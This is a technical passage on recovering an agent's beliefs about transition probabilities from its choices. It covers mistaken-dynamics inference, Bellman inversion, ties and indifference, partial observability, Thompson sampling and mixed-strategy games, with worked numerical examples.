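Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this gap between belief and reality. They assume that a person knows the goal and chooses by softmax, but may misunderstand how the controls work. Their algorithm searches for the beliefs about the controls that would make the person's actions most likely.

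One goal isn't enough for this. If a person is always trying to reach the same place, the algorithm can explain anything they do by attributing to them the belief that every action leads straight there. Several goals rule out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to explain what the person does for every goal. In simulations, the recovered dynamics became more accurate as the number of goals increased.

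Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. When the computer translated each player's inputs into actions that had the effect the player seemed to expect, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

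This is only indirect evidence that the algorithm found the players' beliefs, since nobody could observe them directly. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help someone who understands gravity but reacts slowly.

### When the observer can see the values

Some agents calculate the value of each action, and an observer with access to their internals can read these values directly. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that the values for enough goals determine the transition probabilities. The goals in this proof are rewards for being in certain states, rather than sequences of sub-goals.

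Write Q(s, a, g) for the total discounted reward the agent expects under goal g if it takes action a in state s. This is an average over the possible next states:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and M(s′, g) is the reward on reaching s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The observer can calculate M from the agent's values, its policy and the rewards, so P is the only unknown.

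Suppose an action can lead to two states, M is 10 for the first and 4 for the second, and the action's value is 7.9. If x is the probability of reaching the first state, then 10x + 4(1 − x) = 7.9, so x is 0.65. With a third possible state, many combinations of probabilities would give the same average, so the observer would need values for a second goal.

If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, one goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards. Each state then has a different M, and the observer only has to find the state whose M matches the action's value. If actions have random effects, the general theorem requires at least as many goals as states, again for almost every choice of rewards. Fewer goals are enough when each action can lead to only a few states.

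These results hold for both stochastic and deterministic policies. Agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus choose by softmax. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for these agents, the method fails for at most finitely many sizes of the bonus, provided the goals are varied enough, such as one for reaching each state. If the values are slightly wrong, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to the error in the values, but the multiplier can be large when the goals are nearly redundant.

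Letcher and colleagues tested the method in FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells, by planning inside the recovered model and measuring how well the plans worked on two goals the agent hadn't trained on:

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result of planning in the recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves always work | 1 | optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves sideways | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
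| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the windy version, the method was given the information that each move leads to a neighbouring cell or leaves the agent in place. The teleporting version needed far fewer than the 68 goals that the general theorem requires.

They also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals for the position of its fingertip. The agents' values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error in the recovered model was only 0.00012. Plans made with that model were nearly optimal even for reaching a particular joint velocity, which none of the training goals had rewarded. Across 42 neural network sizes, agents that performed better almost always had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Their theorems don't explain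 this success, because they require goals that cover the whole state space, and the Reacher goals don't.

An observer who sees only softmax choices has less to work with, because the choices give differences between the Q-values in each state and not the values themselves. The observer can fill the gap if they know what one action does in every state. Suppose the agent has an action that leaves it where it is, and its values include the entropy bonus. If it stays put in state s with probability π, the value V of being there satisfies V = r + γV − (log π)/β, where r is the reward for being in s and γ is the discount factor. So

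V = (r − (log π)/β) / (1 − γ).

An agent that rarely stays put must expect something better elsewhere, and the formula gives the size of the difference. Once the observer has V for every state and goal, they can calculate the Q-values from the choice probabilities and apply the method of Letcher and colleagues. An and colleagues use a similar step for decisions that continue indefinitely, and they too must assume they know people's beliefs about one action in every state.

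### Can the observer separate error from belief?

All of this relies on a model of how the agent errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer one from behaviour alone. They treat a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, a person who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it.

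Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Other absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that a person is rewarded only for doing whatever they in fact do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or rationality that no amount of observation can provide.

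The robot is an easier case because the observer gives it the goal. Simulations by Reddy and colleagues suggest that knowing the goal helps a great deal. A method that had to learn rewards and mistaken dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the dynamics from tasks with known rewards.

Even when the robot's goal is known, different combinations of beliefs and errors can produce the same choices. A robot that believes p is 0.35 and has a sensitivity of 4 takes branch b 23% of the time. So does a robot that believes p is 0.65 and has a sensitivity of −4, which means it tends to pick the branch it thinks is worse. The bet with a certain winner distinguishes the two, because the second robot would choose the certain loser 98% of the time.

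This works only if the robot errs in the same way on both bets. If its sensitivity were 4 on the known bet but 2 on the other, the same choices would mean that it believed p was 0.2. People's errors do vary in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The observer can calibrate on more bets, and on bets more like the one in question, but must always assume something about how the robot's errors on those bets relate to its errors on the unknown one.

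An observer who only wants to know p, and not what the robot believes about it, can avoid this assumption. The robot that believes p is 0.65 and errs backwards on this bet wins exactly as often as the one that believes p is 0.35. The guarantees that need no error model apply to both robots and place p between 0.34 and 0.54.

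## What follows if the randomness is indifference?

An agent that expects to do equally well with either of two actions is indifferent between them and may choose at random. The first action on an either-or goal usually has a large effect on the agent's chance of success, so indifference there is rare and determines the value of p. If a choice never affects success, an observer learns nothing about p from the agent's indifference.

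### What a tie reveals

Suppose the robot is exactly optimal and faces an either-or goal with two attempts and a cut-off of 0. Branch a wins only if both attempts fail, so F = (1 − p)². An optimal agent randomizes only between equally good options. So if the robot sometimes takes branch a and sometimes branch b, then (1 − p)² = ½ and p is about 0.293.

Every mixture of tied branches is optimal, so it doesn't matter how often the robot takes each one. The observer only has to see it take each branch once from the same history. If the robot always chose branch a in a tie, the observer could conclude only that p is at most 0.293.

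For each n and each k below n, exactly one value of p makes the branches tie, because F falls steadily as p rises. With 20 attempts, this value is about 0.328 at k = 6 and 0.377 at k = 7. If an optimal robot takes branch b at k = 6 and branch a at k = 7, we can infer only that p lies between these values. If it mixes at k = 6, we can infer that p equals the tie value there, about 0.328.

Indifference reveals less when a goal compares two unknown probabilities. Suppose the robot again has to reach either end and return to the middle on the next step. If an optimal robot sometimes goes to the left end and sometimes to the right, p_L and p_R must be equal, but they could both be 0.2 or both be 0.8.

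Exact ties are rare on either-or goals, as they are for rewards on states. For each pair of n and k, only one value of p produces a tie, so a value drawn at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of producing one. The only fraction that can produce a tie is one half, so a value such as 0.35 cannot. Multiplying out 2F − 1, which is zero at a tie, gives a polynomial in p with whole-number coefficients and a constant term of 1. Any fraction in lowest terms that makes such a polynomial zero has a numerator of 1. In terms of 1 − p, the constant term is −1, so the numerator of 1 − p must also be 1, and only p = 1/2 meets both conditions.

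For a given number of attempts, an optimal robot can also randomize at no more than one cut-off, because F rises with k and so equals one half at most once.

### Near-ties

A robot that is only close to optimal can choose at random even when one option is better than the other. At δ = 0.1, choosing by a fair coin toss implies only that F is between 0.444 and 0.556. With two attempts and a cut-off of 0, p could then be anywhere from 0.255 to 0.333. With 20 attempts and a cut-off of 6, p could be between about 0.31 and 0.34.

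Such a robot may not be indifferent. It might know that one branch wins 55% of the time and still not always take it, or it might not know which branch is better.

Near-ties occur only in a narrow range of cut-offs. With 1,000 attempts and p = 0.5, F is between 0.444 and 0.556 only at the four cut-offs from 498 to 501. If a robot tosses a fair coin at all 50 cut-offs from 475 to 524, its failure rate at 475 and 524 is about 47%. No other value of p would make all 50 cut-offs near-ties, because changing p brings one end of the range closer to a tie and moves the other further away.

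A robot that is unsure of p can be nearly indifferent over a wider band of cut-offs. Suppose it considers every value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely. By its estimate, branch a's chance of winning rises gradually as k goes from 400 to 600, and is between 0.444 and 0.556 at about 22 cut-offs. If p is really 0.5, a robot that tosses a coin at all of these has a failure rate of about a third at the lowest and highest of them. So real ties can't explain why a robot chooses at random at many cut-offs. It may be ignorant of p, or it may be influenced by something other than its chance of success.

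### Randomness that costs nothing

Richens and colleagues use goals with no deadline, so after placing its bet, the robot can return to the right end by any route that is certain to get there.

If moves to the left and right are equally reliable, a robot that always goes right makes one attempt every three steps on average, and a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step makes one every 18. The second robot needs about 360 steps to make 20 attempts, while the first needs about 60, but both have the same chance of winning the bet. An observer can't learn anything about p from the coin tosses, because they would work equally well for any value of p above zero.

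With a deadline, this wandering would lower the robot's chance of success. In 100 steps, the robot that always goes right makes about 33 attempts on average, while the wandering one makes fewer than six and so would rarely complete 20. Coin tosses that do no harm on one goal can therefore make another very hard to reach. To learn from an agent's randomness, an observer first has to work out how much it could have reduced the agent's chance of reaching its goal.

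### An agent that can't see where it is

Cifuentes gives the clearest case of randomness that doesn't hurt an agent's performance. He extends his theorem for stochastic agents to agents that can't see the full state and instead receive, at each step, an observation whose probability depends on the state. For example, the robot's sensor might sometimes fail to report its position. In the extreme case, all five places look the same to the robot.

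He proves that the first action still reveals p, with the same error bound as before. As we saw, a robot that makes every move at random after placing its bet has the best possible chance of winning. Such a robot doesn't use its sensor, so a poor sensor leaves the best chances at F on branch a and 1 − F on branch b.

A blind robot therefore faces the same limits on its bet as one that sees everything. Its first move has to reflect the odds, but every later move can be random. According to Cifuentes, the robot only has to understand the arithmetic of which bet is more likely to win when it moves at random.

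The proof uses random moves because they work in every environment, but an agent with memory could follow a suitable list of moves instead. In the row of five places, a blind robot can keep going right.

The result, which Cifuentes admits is somewhat counterintuitive, makes more sense given that the goals refer to the true states and not to what the agent observes. A blind robot can make its 20th attempt and win its bet without knowing it has done either. Its observations never change, so it couldn't have learned p from them. Its knowledge of p would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a trainer who could see the row and tell the robot which bets it had won.

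If goals referred only to observations, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing p, because nothing it did would change what it observed. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an observer could recover when the agent sees only part of its environment.

He also warns that the result might fail if taking longer counted against the agent. Moving at random would no longer be optimal, and a time limit could favour one of the bets. A failed outward move leaves the robot at the right end of its row, where it can try again at once, while a successful one puts it back in the middle, two moves away. Runs with few successes therefore finish sooner, so a deadline favours branch a. The robot might then switch to branch a at a lower cut-off, and an observer who ignored the deadline would underestimate p.

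### When an agent needs its randomness

A robot that could just as well go straight to its target doesn't need to wander, but some agents can't succeed without randomising. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, two of which look identical to the agent. It has to take a different action in each of those two to reach the third. An agent with no memory that never randomises takes the same action in both, so it never arrives. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random arrives with probability 1.

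This agent needs to randomise, but with no deadline it can do so in any proportions. It would eventually succeed even if it chose one of the actions only 1% of the time, so the observer learns almost nothing from the proportions. A memoryless agent that succeeded without randomising would be more informative, because it would show that one action was enough in both states.

Memory can remove the need for randomness. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan describe two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one of two actions earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action differs between the states. If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a memoryless deterministic agent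 earns at most −8, because it gets at most one reward and then only penalties. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and earn at least 8. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) has a similar example, in which the best deterministic agent without memory succeeds two thirds of the time. Randomising improves on this but never makes success certain, whereas a deterministic agent with memory always succeeds.

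When time matters, the proportions can carry information. Suppose a robot without memory shuttles between two rooms that look alike. In one room, action a gets it across with probability x and action b does nothing. In the other, b gets it across with probability y and a does nothing. If the robot takes action a with probability q, a round trip takes on average

1/(qx) + 1/((1 − q)y)

steps. This is shortest when q/(1 − q) = √(y/x). With x = 0.9 and y = 0.4, the best q is 0.4 and a round trip takes about 6.9 steps. An observer who sees that q is 0.4, and knows that the robot is as fast as possible, can calculate that x/y = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. This gives the ratio of the two probabilities but not their levels.

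The robot isn't indifferent here, since every other value of q makes it slower. But a slightly wrong q slows it only a little. A fair coin gives a round trip of about 7.2 steps, only 4% longer than the best q does, and an observer who assumed the fair coin was optimal would conclude that x and y were equal. So an observer can reliably infer facts about the world from the proportions only if the agent is very close to optimal. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives another case with a single best mixture. An agent that can't tell three states apart and has no memory does best by taking one of its two actions about 39% of the time.

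*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* gives a limit on how much randomness a memoryless agent can need. A deterministic policy gives a positive probability to one action for each observation. Suppose there are m actions and u ambiguous observations, meaning observations that more than one state can produce. Then some best memoryless policy needs at most u(m − 1) further positive probabilities, and this limit can't be lowered in general. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze senses only the walls around it, and two positions that look the same require moves in opposite directions. The maze has four actions and ten possible observations, two of them ambiguous, so the agent needs at most 6 extra positive probabilities, while a policy that randomised everywhere could have 30.

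### Predicting observations instead of states

Cifuentes can recover the probabilities of hidden transitions because his goals refer to hidden states. If goals refer instead to what the agent can observe, the observer can recover only the agent's predictions of future observations. Nayebi builds his theorems for partly hidden environments around these predictions.

In his set-up, the agent sees a history of observations and actions, and then learns that it will carry out a fixed sequence of further actions. Before acting, it bets for or against some event in the observations that will follow. The bet is the agent's only choice and has no effect on the environment, so the agent cannot wander idly.

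Nayebi's lemma on wrong bets again links the agent's average shortfall, δ̄, to how often it bets wrongly. Suppose δ̄ is 1% and half of the bets are on events with a probability of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. On those bets, the agent can back the less likely side at most 3% of the time on average, so it must be able to predict which side is more likely when the odds are this clear.

Bets of this kind don't reveal the size of a probability, and Nayebi solves this by adding lotteries. If an exactly optimal agent sometimes backs the event and sometimes chooses a lottery that wins 75% of the time, it must be indifferent between them, so the event's probability is exactly 0.75. If he also assumes that predictions change by a linear rule after each action and observation, he can recover that rule. This in effect gives the observer a model of how observations follow from actions, but it doesn't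 identify the hidden states behind them.

He also proves that the agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other. An agent that has forgotten which history occurred must bet on the event with the same probability in both cases. If this probability is q, the agent bets wrongly with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. Each wrong bet wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, a shortfall of two thirds. The average shortfall over the two histories is therefore one third, whatever q is.

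Randomness can't make up for lost memory here because a bet gives the agent only one chance. It did in Cifuentes's three-state example, where the agent could keep trying until it happened to take the right action.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an agent that can see its current state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and any sufficiently good policy is likely to reach that state in both. An agent whose memory is the same in both will choose each action with the same probability in both, so in at least one environment it takes the wrong action at least half the time. If an agent performs better than this error rate would allow, its memory must differ between the environments. The theorem allows stochastic policies, but it shows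 only that the agent's memory must differ. To recover the transition probabilities from that memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that it contains enough information to predict how well the agent would do on a range of simple test goals.

An observer who wants to test an agent's predictions after a particular history must be able to produce that history repeatedly. Goyal and Yadav assume that the observer can reset the environment. Their paper, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of how its observations change.

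Exactly the same history can take a very long time to recur. If two observations are equally likely at each step, a particular sequence of ten observations appears about once in 1,024 resets, and each further step doubles the wait. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. This exponentially reduces the number of samples needed and adds only a small, bounded error.

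## What follows if the agent is exploring?

An agent explores when it takes an action to find out what will happen. Its choices depend on what it believes about its world, and those beliefs may be wrong while it is still learning. An observer can read some learners' beliefs in great detail, but can't tell from the beliefs alone whether they are true.

### Why learners choose at random

A learner that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover a better one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulate a learner with three actions that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The learner starts by considering every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), so it expects each action to work half the time. If it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice, it may keep choosing that action indefinitely.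 It will then accurately estimate the worst action's success rate at 0.7 but still expect the best action to work only half the time.

Random choice is a simple way out of this trap. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. Another method rewards the agent during training for the entropy of its policy, so that it learns to keep some randomness in its choices. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) calls exploration undirected if it ignores what the agent still has to learn, as the ε-greedy rule does.

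Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores in a directed way. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true, typically for a whole episode. The probability that it takes an action therefore equals the probability it assigns to that action being best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. An ε-greedy agent would explore the second and third equally often, although the second is almost certainly not the best.

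Exploration doesn't require randomness. A Bayesian planner can calculate the value of each experiment and deterministically choose the best, as *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) notes for simple slot-machine problems. But the calculation is usually intractable, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Thompson sampling as a common approximation to it.

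### Random actions and entropy bonuses

On an either-or goal with two actions, an ε-greedy agent behaves exactly like the robot that slips at a fixed rate, so its exploratory moves contain no information about p. After subtracting them, the observer is left with the agent's current best guess about which branch is better.

If there are more than two actions, the exploratory moves at least reveal ε. With five actions, three place neither bet and are certain to fail, so an agent that understands the goal takes them only when exploring. If it takes them 3% of the time in total, ε must be 5%.

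Designers often reduce ε as training goes on. Yamin and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.05 over 3,000 episodes. An observer who tested their agents at the start would have seen only random moves, even if the agents had already learned something.

An entropy bonus produces randomness that varies with value. Suppose branches a and b are worth v_a and v_b to the agent, and it earns an extra λ for each unit of entropy in its choice. If it takes branch a with probability q, it maximises

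q v_a + (1 − q) v_b − λ[q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = (v_a − v_b)/λ, which is softmax choice with sensitivity β = 1/λ. An agent with λ = 0.25 that believes p is 0.35 takes branch b 23% of the time when n is 1 and k is 0, just like the error-prone robot with β = 4. The observer can recover p from this frequency in the same way, although this agent isn't making mistakes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes that the best policy is random whenever λ is positive, so the agent would keep choosing at random even if it knew its world perfectly.

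The bonus can also mislead the observer, because the agent values future randomness as well. Suppose two actions give the same chance of success, but the first leads to a state with four equally good actions and the second to a state with only one. The agent expects an extra bonus of λ log 4 after the first action, so it is four times as likely to choose that action, whatever λ is. An observer who assumed λ was 0.25 and ignored the future bonus would conclude that the first action was 35 percentage points more likely to succeed. The observer can avoid this error by using goals for which both actions lead to the same later choices.

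The size of the bonus also matters. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in training for long-form reasoning, a small bonus produces hardly any exploration, while a large one can make the policy uniform. An observer can't learn anything about p from a uniform policy.

### Reading beliefs from Thompson sampling

The papers on world-model theorems don't apply their methods to Thompson sampling, but we can work out what they would reveal if they did. As we saw, the two branches tie at a single value of p, and branch a is the better bet below that value. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws a value of p from its beliefs and takes branch a if the draw is below the tie. So its chance of taking branch a equals the probability it assigns to p being below the tie.

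Suppose the agent started with a uniform prior and has seen 3 successes in 10 attempts. Its belief about p is then a Beta(4, 8) distribution, with a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With one attempt and a cut-off of 0, the branches tie at p = 0.5. The agent considers it about 89% likely that p is below 0.5, so it takes branch a about 89% of the time.

By varying k, the observer can read out the whole distribution. With 20 attempts, the same agent gives these answers:

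| k | Branch a is better if p is below | Chance of taking branch a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.43 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 12 | 0.62 | 98% |

The difference between two rows is the probability the agent assigns to the values in between. For example, it assigns a 53% chance to p being between 0.23 and 0.43. More attempts give more cut-offs, which show the agent's beliefs in finer detail. An observer who knew that the agent had started with a uniform prior could work out from the mean and spread of those beliefs that it had seen 3 successes in 10 attempts.

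Nayebi's estimate, which sums the agent's chances of taking branch b over all cut-offs, is approximately the mean of this distribution. Each term in the sum is the probability that p is above one of the ties. The ties are almost evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so the average of these probabilities is close to the mean. In our example with 20 attempts, the sum is 6.61 and the estimate is (6.61 − ½)/20, or about 0.31. With 1,000 attempts, the estimate is 0.333.

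An agent that always took the bet it thought more likely to win would reveal much less. On deep goals, it would switch from branch b to branch a near the median of its beliefs, which is 0.32 here. If it had seen 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would switch at about 0.30. The observer would get similar estimates in both cases and couldn't tell that one rested on a hundred times as much evidence. With Thompson sampling, the difference is obvious, because the better-informed agent would take branch a almost every time when n is 1 and k is 0.

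The observer has to know that the agent is using Thompson sampling. If they wrongly assumed the 89% came from softmax choice with β = 4, they would calculate that the agent believed p to be 0.24.

### A learner may not be competent yet

The theorems concern policies that already succeed often enough, and a learner's policy may not succeed that often. The robot that tossed a coin between the best policies for two worlds behaves like a Thompson sampler that considers each world equally likely. We saw that an observer can't tell from that robot's policy which world is real, and if the robot is a learner, it doesn't know either.

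A Thompson sampler that assigns probability w to the real world succeeds at least w times as often as the best policy, because with probability w it samples the real world and follows a best policy for it. Its failure rate relative to the best policy is therefore at most 1 − w. If the sampler considers only a few possible worlds, a little evidence can bring that rate below one half.

But if its beliefs are spread smoothly over all values of p, no amount of evidence brings its failure rate below one half at every depth. Suppose p is really 0.35 and the agent has seen 3 successes in 10 attempts. It then assigns a 57% probability to p being below 0.35. If a goal involves very many attempts and the cut-off is just below 0.35n, branch b almost always wins, but the agent takes branch a 57% of the time and so fails 57% of the time. If the cut-off is just above 0.35n, branch a almost always wins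 and the failure rate is 43%. These two rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Cifuentes's theorem requires a failure rate below one half on every goal, so it can't cover such an agent at unlimited depth.

It can still cover the agent up to a limited depth, which grows with experience. Suppose the agent's belief about p rests on as many attempts as the goal requires. If the belief is centred exactly on the truth, the agent takes each branch about as often as that branch wins. When the better branch wins with probability u, the failure rate is then

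1 − (u² + (1 − u)²)/u = 3 − 2u − 1/u,

which is never more than 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. If the belief is off by one standard deviation, the highest failure rate is about 42%, and if it is off by two, about 69%. With ten times as much experience, even a belief that is off by two standard deviations keeps the failure rate below 40%. (These figures use the normal approximation.)

Nayebi's theorem suits learners better because it requires only a low average failure rate. On very deep goals about a single transition, a Thompson sampler's average failure rate over all cut-offs equals the average distance between the values of p it draws and the true p. For our agent, this distance is about 0.11 if p is 0.35. The mean of the agent's beliefs can't be further from the true p than this average distance, and here it is off by only 0.02.

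### Competence by the agent's own lights

Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem that doesn't require the agent to be right about the world. It assumes that the agent has a model of the world and that its failure rate would be at most δ if the model were true. The same proof then works with the agent's model in place of the real environment, so the observer recovers what the agent believes.

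The variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to argue that capable agents must have one. Richens and colleagues suggest that it may appeal as an alternative to Savage's representation theorem. Savage's theorem requires preferences over all the available actions, while the variant needs only a policy, even one that isn't the best by the agent's own beliefs.

The model in the variant is a single set of transition probabilities, but a learner is usually unsure which set is right, and this changes what it expects from repeated attempts. If our agent were certain that p was 1/3, it would give two successes in a row a probability of 1/9, or 11%. Because it is uncertain, a first success would raise its estimate of p from 4/12 to 5/13, so it gives two successes a probability of 4/12 × 5/13, or about 13%. Its distribution over the number of successes is therefore wider than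 a binomial distribution, and on deep goals most of that spread comes from its uncertainty about p.

As a result, deeper goals no longer make the estimate as precise as we like. Suppose a deterministic agent with these beliefs has a failure rate of at most 20%, judged by its own beliefs. On very deep goals, the value of k/n at which it switches to branch a must lie between the 44.4th and 55.6th percentiles of its beliefs, which are about 0.30 and 0.34. This range doesn't narrow as n grows, but the observer still learns roughly the median of the agent's beliefs.

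Thompson sampling gives the agent a low failure rate by this standard. When n is 1 and k is 0, our agent believes that branch a wins two thirds of the time and branch b one third. It takes branch b 11% of the time, so its failure rate is about 6% by its own estimate. On very deep goals, it takes each branch as often as it expects that branch to win, so this failure rate is again at most about 17%.

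The agent gains nothing by exploring on an either-or goal, because it makes the same attempts and sees the same outcomes whichever bet it places. A Bayesian planner would therefore always take the bet it thought more likely to win, and an observer who used only either-or goals would find no sign that the planner ever explored.

### Agents that learn while we question them

A policy can depend on the whole history, so an agent that keeps learning still has a single fixed policy in the formal sense, which includes how it learns. The theorems can apply to such an agent if it meets their standard from the moment it receives the goal. This is demanding for an either-or goal, because the agent has to choose an option before it makes any of the attempts from which it could learn p.

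An experiment by Yamin and colleagues shows how quickly an agent's knowledge can change within an episode. Their agents walk along a corridor to a fork and have to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the environments, the controls for up and down are swapped, and most of the agents aren't told whether theirs are. Nothing in the corridor reveals this, so these agents can find out only by entering an arm.

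Yamin and colleagues tried to predict from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the predictions were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. When agents with memory came back to the fork after trying an arm, the predictions were right at least 97% of the time. For an agent without memory, they were still no better than chance.

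If these agents had been forced to commit to an arm on their first visit, none could have done better than a coin toss. Because they could turn back, those with memory reached the correct end in 75% to 88% of episodes. The agent without memory did so in only 19%, less than the 50% expected from picking an arm at random and sticking with it, because it often dithered at the fork. Success at a task that allows experiments therefore shows that an agent can find out how its world works, but not that it knew beforehand.

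Questioning a learner can also change its beliefs. If the observer poses one either-or goal with 20 attempts at each of the 21 cut-offs and lets the agent carry them all out, the agent makes 420 attempts at the move in question. If it began with 3 successes in 10, the standard deviation of its beliefs would fall from 0.13 to about 0.02. Its first answers would be based on far less experience than its last, so together they wouldn't describe its beliefs at any one time. To prevent this, the observer can record only the first action and restore a saved copy of the agent before the next question.

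Letting the agent learn during the questioning would make its answers more accurate, but an observer who cares about p and not about the agent's beliefs could estimate p about as well by counting the successes in those 420 attempts. Inferring p from the agent's policy saves effort only if the agent learned about its world before the questioning began.

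## What follows if the agent is mixing strategically?

An agent mixes strategically when it randomises so that an opponent can't predict its next move. In equilibrium, how often it takes each action depends on the opponent's payoffs. As stated, the theorems don't cover such an agent, because they assume a world that doesn't adapt to it.

### A game that punishes predictability

Two players, Row and Column, each choose H or T without seeing the other's choice:

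| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays H | Row earns 4, Column 0 | Row earns 0, Column 1 |
| Row plays T | Row earns 0, Column 1 | Row earns 1, Column 0 |

If Row always plays H, Column will learn to play T, and Row will earn nothing. Row will also earn nothing with any other deterministic rule that Column can work out. If Row tosses a fair coin, it earns at least ½ on average whatever Column does.

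In a Markov decision process, randomising can't help, because the value of an action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. But when Row plays H more often against Column, Column plays T more often, which makes H worth less.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is mixed if the players randomise. This game has no equilibrium without randomness, because for any pair of fixed choices, one player could gain by switching.

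To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose Column plays H with probability c. Row expects 4c from H and 1 − c from T, and will randomise only if these are equal, so c = 1/5. If Row plays H with probability r, Column expects 1 − r from H and r from T, so by the same reasoning r = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row earns 0.8 on average and Column earns 0.5.

### Whose incentives does a mixture reveal?

We found each player's mixture from the other player's payoffs. If Row's prize for matching on H rises from 4 to 9, Column plays H only one time in ten, but Row still plays H half the time. An observer can infer from Row's mixture that Column gains equally from either kind of mismatch, but can't infer anything about Row's own prizes. Column's mixture depends only on the ratio of Row's prizes, so prizes of 8 and 2 would give the same mixture as 4 and 1.

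Both players are indifferent between H and T in equilibrium. An indifferent agent with no opponent can mix in any proportions, but Row can't safely do so. If Row played H 60% of the time and Column noticed, Column would always play T, and Row's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

The fact that Row randomises at all is also informative. An observer who knows Row's prizes, and knows that Row is choosing optimally against Column's strategy, can infer that Column plays H exactly one time in five, because at any other frequency Row would have a single best choice.

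In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent's incentives are the agent's own with the sign reversed. Suppose the robot with five places has to reach either end and be back in the middle on the next step. A rival secretly blocks the way back from one end, and wants the robot to fail. If p_L is 0.2 and p_R is 0.8, the robot's equilibrium strategy is to go left 80% of the time, because the rival mostly guards the right. (The rival blocks the right end 80% of the time, so the robot succeeds 16% of the time whichever way it goes.)

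An observer who didn't know about the rival and assumed a failure rate of at most 20% would conclude from the inequality for stochastic agents that p_L is at least three quarters of p_R, when it is only a quarter. They could recover the correct ratio if they knew that the robot and its rival were in equilibrium, because p_R/p_L would then equal the robot's odds of going left, 80 to 20.

But a competent player doesn't have to play the equilibrium mixture. If Row plays H one time in five, it earns 0.8 on average whatever Column does. The equilibrium coin toss also earns 0.8 on average if Column plays its own equilibrium strategy, but could earn as little as 0.5 otherwise. A cautious Row might therefore prefer the first mixture, which depends on Row's own prizes. An observer who took it for equilibrium play would wrongly conclude that Column gains four times as much from a mismatch when Row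 plays H as when Row plays T. Inferring payoffs from mixtures therefore requires assuming equilibrium, which competence alone doesn't imply.

### What an opponent does to the theorems

Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi all assume that the transition probabilities never change. An opponent who adapts can break this assumption.

Suppose the rival always blocks the end that the robot used last. If the robot keeps trying the right end, it gets back to the middle at most once. If it alternates between the ends, the rival always blocks the end it isn't using, and the move back from the right succeeds with probability p_R every time. The chance of success therefore depends on which end the robot used last, so the number of successes in n attempts no longer follows a binomial distribution with a single p, as the proofs require.

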